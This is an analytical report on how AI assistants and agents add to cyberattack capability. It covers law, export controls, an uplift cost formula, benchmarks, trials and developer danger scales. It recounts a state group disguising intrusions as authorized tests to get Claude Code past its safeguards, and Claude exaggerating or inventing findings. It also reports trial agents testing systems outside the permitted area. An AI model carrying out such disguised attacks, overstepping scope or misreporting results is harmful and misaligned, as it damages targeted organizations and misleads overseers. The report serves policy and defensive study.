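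A Metasploit module that attacks a single flaw loses its value as people patch that flaw. Cobalt Strike, another attack tool, doesn't depend on any one flaw, so no patch ends its usefulness and defenders have to keep detecting it. General help from an AI assistant also stays useful after any one flaw is patched.

An assistant also changes one of Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions by making attackers better able to apply published research. A technical paper that only a few hundred people could use may become more dangerous years later, when a model can apply it for anyone who asks. The model can also help defenders apply the paper, but they still have to get their fixes installed.

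### Where the law drew the line

Article 6 of the 2001 Budapest Convention, a widely adopted treaty on computer crime, covers attack tools. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the drafters debated dual-use programs at length. They rejected a ban limited to tools designed exclusively for crime because it would have been almost impossible to enforce, since prosecutors would have had to prove that a tool had no other purpose. They also rejected a ban that covered every tool and relied on the defendant's intent alone.

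Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime sets two conditions. The tool must be "designed or adapted primarily" for an offense such as illegal access, and the person who makes, sells or distributes it must specifically intend such a use. The article explicitly excludes tools for authorized testing or for protecting a system. A general-purpose AI assistant would rarely meet the first condition, but a user who had one write malware for an attack could meet both.

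Article 6 can apply to people who neither write nor host a tool. "Making available" includes compiling links to tools, so a person with the necessary intent can commit the offense by pointing criminals to someone else's program. Countries may opt out of much of the article, but they must still criminalize selling or distributing stolen passwords and access codes, which anyone who has them can use without skill or adaptation.

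Export controls on attack tools caused problems because they also covered information. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on controlling exports of weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", largely out of concern about companies selling spying tools to repressive governments. The controls applied to products for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it. In export law "technology" includes technical information, so a researcher who sent a foreign vendor the details of an exploit might have needed a license.

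Katie Moussouris served on the American expert group that spent years renegotiating the text. Moussouris later wrote Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, an essay against a later set of controls. It recalls that the 2013 language accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure, incident response and coordinated defense, and could have caused "catastrophic delays" for defenders. The React team had two days to work privately with hosting companies on React2Shell, so it would have had little time to apply for licenses.

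In 2017 the members exempted technology that people share for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Both exemptions depend on the purpose of the exchange and on the recipient, who must be responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the fix. An assistant talking to an anonymous user often can't confirm the user's purpose or role.

In the United States, the First Amendment limits what the government can do about explanations. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), considered material ranging from bomb recipes to articles about security flaws. He concluded that the government should be able to restrict such speech in three cases:

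- The speaker tells a few people who the speaker knows are likely to use the information for a crime.
- The information has almost no lawful use, as with other people's passwords.
- The information could lead to extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

Most explanations of computer attacks fall outside all three. An assistant's private answer could fall under the first if the user had announced a criminal plan. But these limits apply to governments, and a company can decline to provide information that is legal to publish.

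Volokh rejects the speaker's intent as a test, partly because intent is hard to prove and courts may guess wrongly. He also doubts that suppression works well. A lawsuit over a manual for contract killers took the book off the market, but opponents of censorship then posted free copies online, making it easier to find than before.

Volokh leaves open whether computer code counts as speech, since a machine can run it without a person reading it. He has no such doubt about a plain-language description of the same program, which is useful only because a person can understand it. In 2005, that person also had to know how to program to use the description. AI models can now turn many such descriptions into working code, so whether people receive a description or the program itself makes less difference to what they can do with it.

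### Five kinds of help

An AI developer can provide five things that are relevant to an attack: a general explanation, advice tailored to the user's situation, working code, execution against a live system, and the model's files. For the React2Shell vulnerability, a general explanation would cover how a server can mishandle incoming data. Tailored advice would tell a user whether a particular server is vulnerable, or why a test of it failed. Working code might be a scanner or an exploit. With execution, the model itself would run the test or the attack. Someone with the files of a capable model could get the other four without going through the developer.

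| What the developer provides | Skill it replaces | Who could get it anyway | Whether the developer can withdraw it | Who can observe its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General explanation | Finding and understanding sources | Anyone willing to study | No | The provider sees the question but not what the user does next |
| Fitted advice | An experienced colleague's judgment | People who know or can hire an expert | Only future advice | The provider sees whatever the user reveals about the situation |
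| Working code | Programming and testing | Programmers, or anyone if a reliable version is public | No, though a patch can make an exploit useless | The provider sees the code; the target may notice an attack |
| Execution against a live system | Skilled operators' labor | Groups with enough skilled staff | Yes, even partway through | The provider sees the model's actions; the target may notice them |
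| The model's files | Any skill the model has | Anyone, if a similar model is already available | No | Usually only the person running the model, until an attack reaches its target |

Linder and colleagues use a similar scale to judge how much a single request contributes to an attack. Searching a private codebase for common flaws makes a minimal contribution, because an attacker would still have to work out how to use them. The contribution is meaningful if the model also writes an exploit. If the model then finds and attacks vulnerable targets, it has automated nearly the whole process.

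The amount of work a model does does not always reflect how much it helps a particular person. A novice with a stolen copy of Cobalt Strike may gain more from a short explanation of an error message than from new code. Help that involves more work by the model can also be easier to control. The provider of a hosted model has a record of any attack the model carries out and can stop it, but may never learn whether a user acted on an explanation.

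Working code from an assistant is the closest equivalent to a published attack tool, but defenders can't study it and write detection rules for it, as they can with a Metasploit module. If the assistant writes different code for each customer, a rule that recognizes one version may also miss the next.

Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. The most common use was offensive tooling, such as malware, at 67.3% of the accounts. But requests for malware are much easier to recognize as misuse than requests for explanations, so attackers who only wanted explanations are probably underrepresented.

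### Whether explaining public information is harmless

A common argument for answering security questions is that the information is already public. Linder and colleagues accept a version of it, noting that help with technically simple tasks may add little to what a person could find by searching the internet. Volokh makes a similar point about banning publications, arguing that most would-be criminals will make the small effort usually needed to find a text.

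The argument that information is already public works well for textbook material. If someone asks what a common type of flaw is or how ransomware generally spreads, refusing protects almost nobody. The argument works less well when the public information is hard to use, because the skill to choose the right material, adapt it and work out why it fails is scarce.

With React2Shell, for example, an expert could tell the genuine proofs of concept from the fakes, while a novice might have spent days on a fake. The Metasploit module made a working method easy to use, which may partly explain why activity around the flaw surged after the module was released.

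Recorded Future found public exploits for only 66 of the 215 vulnerabilities it saw attackers using in the first half of 2026. It cautions that a public exploit isn't necessarily reliable or independently tested. For the other 149 vulnerabilities, attackers presumably wrote their own exploits or got them privately. An assistant that could write those exploits would offer far more than a search engine does.

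Public availability also varies within a single topic. Linder and colleagues compare two almost identical questions about making a program start automatically, one for Windows computers and one for a particular brand of network equipment. Both questions fall into the same category in each of three standard frameworks for describing attacks. Experts rated the Windows answer as apprentice-level work that legitimate users often need, and the network equipment answer as expert-level work that legitimate users seldom need. They also rated the network equipment answer as riskier, partly because intruders are harder to detect on that equipment.

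Unlike a written guide, an assistant can also respond when something goes wrong. A guide gives every reader the same steps, and a beginner whose system behaves differently from the one described may get stuck. People could always ask a forum or an experienced friend, but a friend might wonder why they wanted to get into a hospital's network. An assistant can also detect a suspicious request, though perhaps not if each question reveals only a small part of the problem.

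This help is limited because an assistant sometimes gives wrong answers, which beginners are least able to notice. Defenders also need help with troubleshooting, usually for the same tools. So although an explanation can matter even when the material is already public, researchers have to measure how much it adds in practice by comparing people who have an assistant with people who don't.

Whether information is public matters less than whether the person asking could have found it, recognized it as correct and made it work. The provider usually doesn't know how skilled that person is, but some answers clearly require more expertise than others.

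### An espionage campaign run through an AI agent

In September 2025, Anthropic detected that a group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into organizations' systems. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the intrusions succeeded. Over ten days, it banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organizations where appropriate and coordinated with the authorities.

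The operators pretended to be doing authorized security tests and split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. Most of their tools were open-source penetration-testing programs. They put most of their own engineering into a framework that connected Claude to those tools and tracked the attack.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. People chose the targets and approved major steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

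These percentages are hard to interpret because tactical work differs from total effort, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured either. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and took a lot of human labor (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten people.

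But a group builds a framework once and can reuse it for every target, so the human share may have been well above 20% for the first intrusion and much lower for later ones.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

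The report drew immediate criticism. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, the traces that would let other organizations check whether the same group had attacked them. A consultant quoted in The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others.

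Beaumont also said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. This is a fair criticism of the report's usefulness to defenders, but it is consistent with Anthropic's account of what Claude contributed. If the tools were ordinary and public, the group was using Claude mainly to operate them. The danger in this case came less from the tools than from a system that could run them against many targets at once.

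Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, raised a more serious problem for that conclusion. She wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had actually sped up and which the group could have done with standard tools. Ordinary scanners run without much human attention, so part of the 80 to 90% may be work that older software would have automated. Klein's figure of ten people is a better indication of what the group saved, but it is one person's estimate.

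The campaign is also weak evidence about novices, because a state-sponsored group probably has skilled staff. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would use an American company's model, where somebody was likely to notice. She suggested that the group may have wanted the attention.

Later evidence on less skilled attackers comes mostly from Anthropic. It concluded from the 832 banned accounts that how well attackers coordinate AI systems now distinguishes high-risk actors from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, the report says AI has removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals, and one of its cases is an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates.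 Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and WDBO, a Florida radio station, quotes the company as saying they "aren't typical misuse".

Broader surveys of attacks describe a slower change. Recorded Future found that most attackers who used AI in the first half of 2026 were improving methods they already had. But it also cites a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as proof that autonomous agents can find, confirm and exploit a weakness with limited human intervention.

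### Separating assistance from execution

Linder and colleagues suggest that a refusal policy could treat assistance and execution separately. Their framework can give the same ratings to a request for a script and a request to carry out the script's actions, even though in the second case the model acts on the user's behalf. A developer might still allow the model to write the script but forbid it from carrying out the actions.

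Klein's history of how attackers have used Claude shows why the difference matters. In March 2025, attackers were copying text from chatbot conversations to build malware and deceptive emails. After Claude Code came out, they used it to write scripts faster. By September, GTG-1002 was using Claude to carry out the intrusions, at a peak rate of several operations per second, which people copying each command from a chat window could not have matched.

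A ban on execution would therefore have denied the group most of what it gained, if Anthropic could have enforced it. But a model's output can cause an attack even when the model has no direct access to the target, because a user can ask for commands and have another program run them automatically. Each request then looks to the provider like an ordinary request for help with code, and only the speed or overall pattern of the requests may reveal what the user is doing.

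Defenders would also lose out if an assistant could write a test but not run it, because they would have to do the slowest part by hand. Sunkavally, for example, lets Claude try its findings on a practice target.

A narrower rule could allow execution on practice systems and require more evidence before the model acts on a live one. This puts the restriction where the risk to other people is greatest. The model must still tell the two apart, and an attacker can describe somebody else's server as a laboratory. But the model has more information than when it writes code for later use, because it can see the system it is connected to, and a server full of real customer records is unlikely to be a training exercise.

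### Models that nobody can recall

All of these restrictions depend on the developer controlling the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by releasing it. Users can then undo the training that makes the model refuse, and the developer can't see what they ask or close their accounts.

A developer that releases an open-weight model loses more control over it than Fortra lost over Cobalt Strike. Fortra and its partners could look for servers communicating with infected machines, and they still needed years of work, a court order and police in several countries. People can run an open-weight model offline. Even if its developer deleted the original files, other people could upload their own copies, as they did with the manual in Volokh's example.

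A model can also become more capable after its release. GTG-1002's framework got more out of Claude than a person typing questions would have, and people can build better frameworks for a model that is already public. A developer that tests an open-weight model before release learns only what it can do with the tools available at the time, and can't add safeguards to the released copies later.

How much a release adds depends on what else is available. Moussouris expected that within months many foreign and open-weight systems would match Claude Fable 5 and Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models at the time. If a similar model is already public, another one gives attackers little, while defenders may value a second choice they can run privately on confidential code. The first release at a new level of ability carries much more risk, because most attackers lack access to that ability until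 then.

Holding back that first release may only give defenders more time, but that helps if they use it. Three months is about twice the median time to patch in Verizon's study, so a delay that long would let many organizations fix the flaws they already know about. It would help owners of industrial equipment less.

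## Estimating how much an AI system adds to an attacker's abilities

Whether to withhold a model or an answer depends partly on what attackers could do without it. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the baseline, meaning the tools, information and other models they already have. Measuring uplift therefore requires knowing how well people do with the baseline alone, as well as how well they do with the AI.

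*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, did much to spread this way of thinking. Amid a debate about whether open-weight models were too dangerous to release, the paper proposed judging them by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what existing technology already makes possible. Kapoor and colleagues found the research of the time insufficient to show how large this added risk was.

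### Why the baseline matters

Suppose attackers who use a certain model break into 12% of their targets. If they would have broken into 2% with a search engine, the model's uplift is 10 percentage points. If they would have reached 10% with a rival model, the uplift is 2 points. If they could have hired an expert who succeeds 15% of the time, the model adds nothing to their chances, though it may save them the expert's fee.

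Each of these baselines fits some attackers. A teenager without money or contacts has little more than a search engine, while a ransomware gang can pay for skill. A rival model belongs in the baseline only if attackers can get it to answer, so a developer can't excuse an answer by pointing to a competitor whose model would refuse. The choice of baseline has practical consequences. When export controls briefly took Claude Fable 5 off the market in 2026, there was a dispute over how much it added to what other models already offered.

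### A worked example

Uplift fits into the rule that an answer should do more good than harm. Answering is worthwhile when:

(1 − *a*)·*b* > *a*·(*p*₁ − *p*₀)·*H*

Here *a* is the share of attackers among the people who ask, and *b* is the benefit to a legitimate asker. An attacker's chance of success is *p*₁ with the answer and *p*₀ without it, so *p*₁ − *p*₀ is the uplift. *H* is the harm a successful attack does.

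The following figures are invented. One asker in a thousand is an attacker (*a* = 0.001), a legitimate asker gains $50, and a successful attack causes $1 million in harm. With an uplift of 2 percentage points, the expected harm per answer is 0.001 × 0.02 × $1,000,000, or $20.

| Share of attackers | Uplift | Expected harm per answer | Expected benefit per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 points | $20 | About $50 |
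| 1 in 1,000 | 10 points | $100 | About $50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 points | $10 | About $50 |

With one attacker in a thousand, the developer should answer if the uplift is below about 5 points and refuse if it is above. For the attackers with a 12% success rate, that means refusing if the baseline is a search engine and answering if it is the rival model, even though the answer itself is the same. In the last row, a tenfold cut in the share of attackers makes even the larger uplift acceptable, which is why a developer might check who its users are.

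Linder and colleagues built their refusal framework from similar factors, but used experts' ratings instead of dollar amounts. They treat an answer's value to an attacker as a combination of how much it raises the likelihood of a successful attack and how much harm the attack would do, though they don't multiply the two. They estimate the added likelihood from how much of the attack the model performs and how much expertise that part would otherwise require.

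The benefit *b* should also be measured against a baseline of what defenders could get elsewhere. If a rival model would answer a defender equally well, this model's answer may be worth only $5, which is less than the cost of even the 2-point uplift. A developer that argues its model adds little for attackers because they have alternatives should therefore accept that defenders may have the same alternatives.

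### What the formula hides

*H* is an average, so rare disasters can dominate it. If one successful attack in a thousand did an extra $1 billion of harm, *H* would rise by $1 million, and the highest acceptable uplift would fall from about 5 points to 2.5. Nobody has enough data on billion-dollar attacks to say whether they make up one in a thousand successful attacks or one in a hundred thousand.

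Linder and colleagues suggest listing the attacks that an answer could plausibly support and using either their average or the worst case. The worst case is simple but very strict. With *H* at $1 billion and the other figures unchanged, a developer would have to refuse anything with an uplift above 0.005 percentage points, which would rule out most of computer security.

Multiplying average uplift by average harm also misestimates the added harm when the people who gain most from an answer aren't the people who do most harm. Suppose nine attackers in ten are novices, whose chance of success rises by 10 percentage points and who do $10,000 of damage when they succeed. The tenth is an expert, whose chance rises by 1 point and who does $10 million. The expected harm of helping one attacker is $10,900, but multiplying the averages gives about $92,000, more than eight times too much. If experts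 gained more than novices, the same method would underestimate the harm.

Repeated requests cause a different problem. An attacker might split a job into ten requests, each of which alone raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. Using the original figures, each adds $1 of expected harm, so all ten pass easily. But if the ten answers together raise the chance by 60 points, they add $600 of expected harm, more than the benefit of about $500 to legitimate users.

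The formula also covers only one attack at a time. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the speed and scale of attacks. If AI lets a skilled group attack thirty organizations in the time it used to spend on three, and its chance of success stays at 30%, the formula shows no gain even though the group does ten times the damage. GTG-1002, the espionage group that used Claude against about 30 organizations, probably gained mostly throughput.

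### What capability tests measure

Researchers estimate uplift in several ways, and few of them measure it directly.

| Method | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Which tasks a model can do, and how models compare | What attackers can do without the model, and whether they need those tasks done |
| Expert testing | How much a model can do in skilled hands | What the same experts could do alone, and what a novice would get |
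| Trials with and without AI | Uplift itself, for particular people, tasks and models | Newer models and defenders who fight back |
| Analysis of costly stages | Which abilities would make attacks cheaper | Whether attackers will adopt them |
| Observed misuse | What attackers actually do with AI | What they would have done otherwise, and misuse that nobody detects |

Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks that are scored automatically. Many are capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Benchmarks are easy to rerun on each new model, so developers publish results for most releases.

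In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda, then at Cisco, objected to treating these scores as measures of danger. They argued that risk depends on how often attackers use an ability and how much harm results, and that benchmarks don't measure the harm and only partly indicate how often the ability will be used. Attackers also have to find the ability cheaper, easier or harder to detect than what they already use.

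Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested a simple kind of misuse, asking a chatbot for help with one step of an attack. They wrote 100 questions in the neutral wording that a real attacker might use and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models answered at least 90% of the questions and got between 33% and 55% right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate because the answers sped up known techniques but didn't let a complete novice carry out an attack.

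That judgment was about models that are now long out of date. Lukošiūtė and Swanda said they would worry more about novices if an open-weight model without safety training scored much higher on their questions, and more generally if software automated the later stages of a ransomware attack. They object mainly to what people conclude from a score, and they concede that broad testing can serve as an early warning, since nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become threatening.

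Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) shows both the value and the limits of public test results. In April 2026 Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability, which sceptics suspected was exaggerated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

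Epoch AI found that the sceptics who had thought the two models equal were relying partly on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly on tests too easy to show a difference between the models.

The index mostly covers writing exploits for known flaws. Epoch AI had no benchmark for finding new flaws that was still hard enough, so it looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 large organizations published. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with equal spending.

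How good Mythos looks at finding flaws depends on what it is compared with. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it as good as elite human researchers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools, and Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's practical advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which saves human time.

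A benchmark score can also understate what a model will do for a determined attacker. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how well they attacked a test network. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, with 13 points. When the testers added a harness (software that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task), Sonnet 5 closed a 67-point gap and rivaled Mythos. Booz Allen says standard benchmarks fail to measure a model's true capacity for attack.

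More computing power has a similar effect. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for an August 2024 model to 9.8 for a February 2026 model. Models also kept improving as AISI let them process more text, with no sign of leveling off. A low-budget test can therefore miss an ability that a state or a rich criminal group could afford to use.

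Expert testers can reveal more of a model's abilities than an automatic test does. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes experts directing GPT-6 Astra to attack a well-protected browser and operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks from them, including one that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file. This is strong evidence of what the model can do, but how much it adds to an expert's abilities remains unknown because OpenAI doesn't say how long the same experts would have needed without it.

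### Trials with and without AI

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give one group of people an AI system, withhold it from another, and set both the same task. Assigning people at random makes the groups comparable. Such trials are expensive, and very few exist for computer attacks. Two notable ones, from 2025 and 2026, suggest different conclusions.

AISI commissioned the larger study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, worked on three attack chains, each running from first access to final goal. Half of them had access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

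Most of the differences between people with and without AI were too small to rule out chance. On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by 5. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave novices the basic skills, or the motivation, to keep going. Novices who finished a challenge with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those who finished without it, though that difference could also be due to chance.

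The study was too small for this result to be evidence of no uplift. If half the participants were novices, each group had about 39 novices, and the margin of error on the difference in completion rates could be as large as 22 percentage points. In the worked example, the threshold for refusing was an uplift of about 5 points. A trial would need nearly 1,400 people to reliably detect a rise from 10% to 15%.

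Refusals may also have lowered the result. Half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured what the models added with their safeguards on. This is the right measure for a hosted model, but it probably underestimates what an open-weight model adds when users have removed its refusals.

The result was out of date soon after it appeared. Four weeks later, some of the same researchers gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, running models publicly available in April 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the people involved did little except deal with frozen processes. In one case a model used progress that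 another model had already made on the target, which may have shortened some of the times.

Sperisen and colleagues compared an agent with the earlier participants instead of running a second trial in which novices used it. But the prompts were simple enough that a novice could probably have written them. The challenges also had no defenders trying to detect and stop the attack, so succeeding in an hour on a practice system doesn't mean the agent could succeed as quickly against a bank.

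In the other trial, from November 2026, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Automation*) recruited 40 experienced people in China and matched them in pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use a newer agent, Claude Code running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same test network and report what they found, and experts gave each confirmed finding between one and eight points.

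| | With AI | Without AI | AI agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 people | 3 of 20 people | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 people | 2 of 20 people | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI scored higher, which is very unlikely to be chance. The best score, 158, still went to someone working without AI. The agent alone scored higher than the average person who used it, but it never got past the outer part of the network. People seem to have helped by directing the agent. Several told it to drop an approach that wasn't working, and then got inside.

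Yu and colleagues found much more uplift than the RAND trial did, and several differences could explain why. Their participants were experienced, their agent could act on its own, and they chose a model that rarely refused. They also scored every finding, whereas the RAND result depends on finishing a whole chain. However, one test network and one model are not much to generalize from.

The no-AI baseline in these trials is also becoming unrealistic. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, nearly all in mainland China, and 95% had used AI tools for that work in the past year. Someone who loses access to one model will rarely go back to working without any. For these people, a trial that compares two models would better measure what a new release adds.

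Contests have more participants but provide weaker comparisons. The training company Hack The Box ran one in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the AI teams completed significantly more challenges. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams did better with AI and less skilled teams did worse, the opposite of the pattern among RAND's novices. But teams chose their own category, so the less skilled teams that used AI may have differed in other ways from those that didn't.

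Other studies can't measure uplift at all. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* followed 41 contestants who all had an AI assistant, and *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared 29 contestants from one year with a single novice who had an AI agent the next year. Both were meant to show how people work with AI, and they are useful for that.

Defenders also benefit from AI. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 58 people judged suspicious emails or signs of intrusion. With AI, they raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions. Similar trials would help estimate *b*, since developers know little more about it than about *H*.

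Trial results go out of date quickly in computer security because the model can do the work itself. Once an agent can finish a task, a trial of people with chatbots no longer shows what a novice can achieve. In biology, a novice with a better chatbot still has to do the laboratory work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

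### Finding the expensive part of an attack

An attack has many stages, and making one easier matters only if that stage was holding the attacker back. If a scam costs $1,000 to write and $99,000 to run, a model that writes it for free saves the scammer 1%.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda think something like this happened with phishing. Studies had shown that AI could write convincing phishing messages, but the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. An industry group did see attacks drop when a provider of free domain names shut down. Writing the messages probably wasn't the hard part, and some scammers may even prefer clumsy messages because they put off everyone except the most gullible.

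Rodriguez and colleagues turned this idea into a method. They began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had recorded, and detailed histories of break-ins. From these they chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and ransomware. They used the break-in histories and experts' estimates to find the stages that require the most time, money or skill from attackers, and picked tests of a model's ability to carry out those stages.

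Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks as AI improves, just as statisticians track inflation by pricing the same basket of goods each year. A model would count as dangerous to the extent that it lowers that cost.

The first results came from an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 unpublished challenges. It succeeded in 40% of the tests of avoiding detection but only about 6% of the tests of exploiting vulnerabilities. Newer models score much higher, but the pattern supports one of the paper's criticisms, that most testers concentrated on exploitation even though the model was already more useful for staying hidden after a break-in.

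Rodriguez and colleagues say that putting a cost on each stage is subjective. A solve rate also doesn't measure how much an attack would cost. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend measuring that cost directly where possible. They cite a 2024 analysis by the evaluation group METR, which found that AI cost about one-thirtieth as much as human labor on tasks both could do. A saving of that size could make it worthwhile for criminals to attack targets they would previously have ignored, even if no single attack became more likely to succeed.

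### Uplift in observed attacks

Reports of real misuse avoid the artificial setting of a test, but they almost never include a baseline. Easterly's objection to Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 therefore applies to most such reports. Klein's estimate of a ten-person team is a rare attempt at a comparison.

National statistics provide another check on such reports. If AI gave many attackers a large advantage, the number or cost of attacks should eventually rise, but phishing figures did not rise in 2023. However, statistics lag behind events and combine AI's effect with other causes, such as the closing of one domain company. They also don't reveal an increase in attackers' abilities if better defense cancels it out. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that slow adoption of AI could also explain the flat figures, in which case the rise would come later.

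Providers can detect misuse only by their own customers. As open-weight models improve, more attackers can use AI without a developer monitoring them, so a decline in the misuse that Anthropic and OpenAI detect could mean that attackers have moved elsewhere.

### From test results to danger levels

OpenAI uses such evidence to place each model on a scale of capability, under rules it calls the Preparedness Framework. The top two levels for cybersecurity are High and Critical, and each requires stronger safeguards than the one below. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

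- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help.
- It can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In June 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol as being at the High capability level. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the model could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but failed to carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets by itself. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, would reach the Critical level. On September 1, it announced that Astra had reached that level.

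Both benchmarks and experts contributed to that decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it made a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. The experts' attacks on the browser and operating system provided evidence about realistic targets.

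OpenAI nevertheless released the model two days later, with stronger safeguards and restricted access to its most advanced security abilities (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI can therefore release a model rated Critical if its safeguards meet the standard that rating requires.

Neither condition for the Critical level includes a baseline. A model that can break into well-protected systems unaided meets the threshold whether it is the first or the tenth to do so. The threshold is easier to apply this way because nobody has to run a human trial or guess what rivals can do. However, the rating measures only how capable a model is, not how much harm its release would add.

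Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for jailbreaks puts the baseline at the center. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modeled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the severity scale on which React2Shell scored 10 out of 10. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and information.
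- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn of it.

The sum of the scores places the jailbreak at one of five levels, from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the result, for example if the model reveals a severe unknown flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

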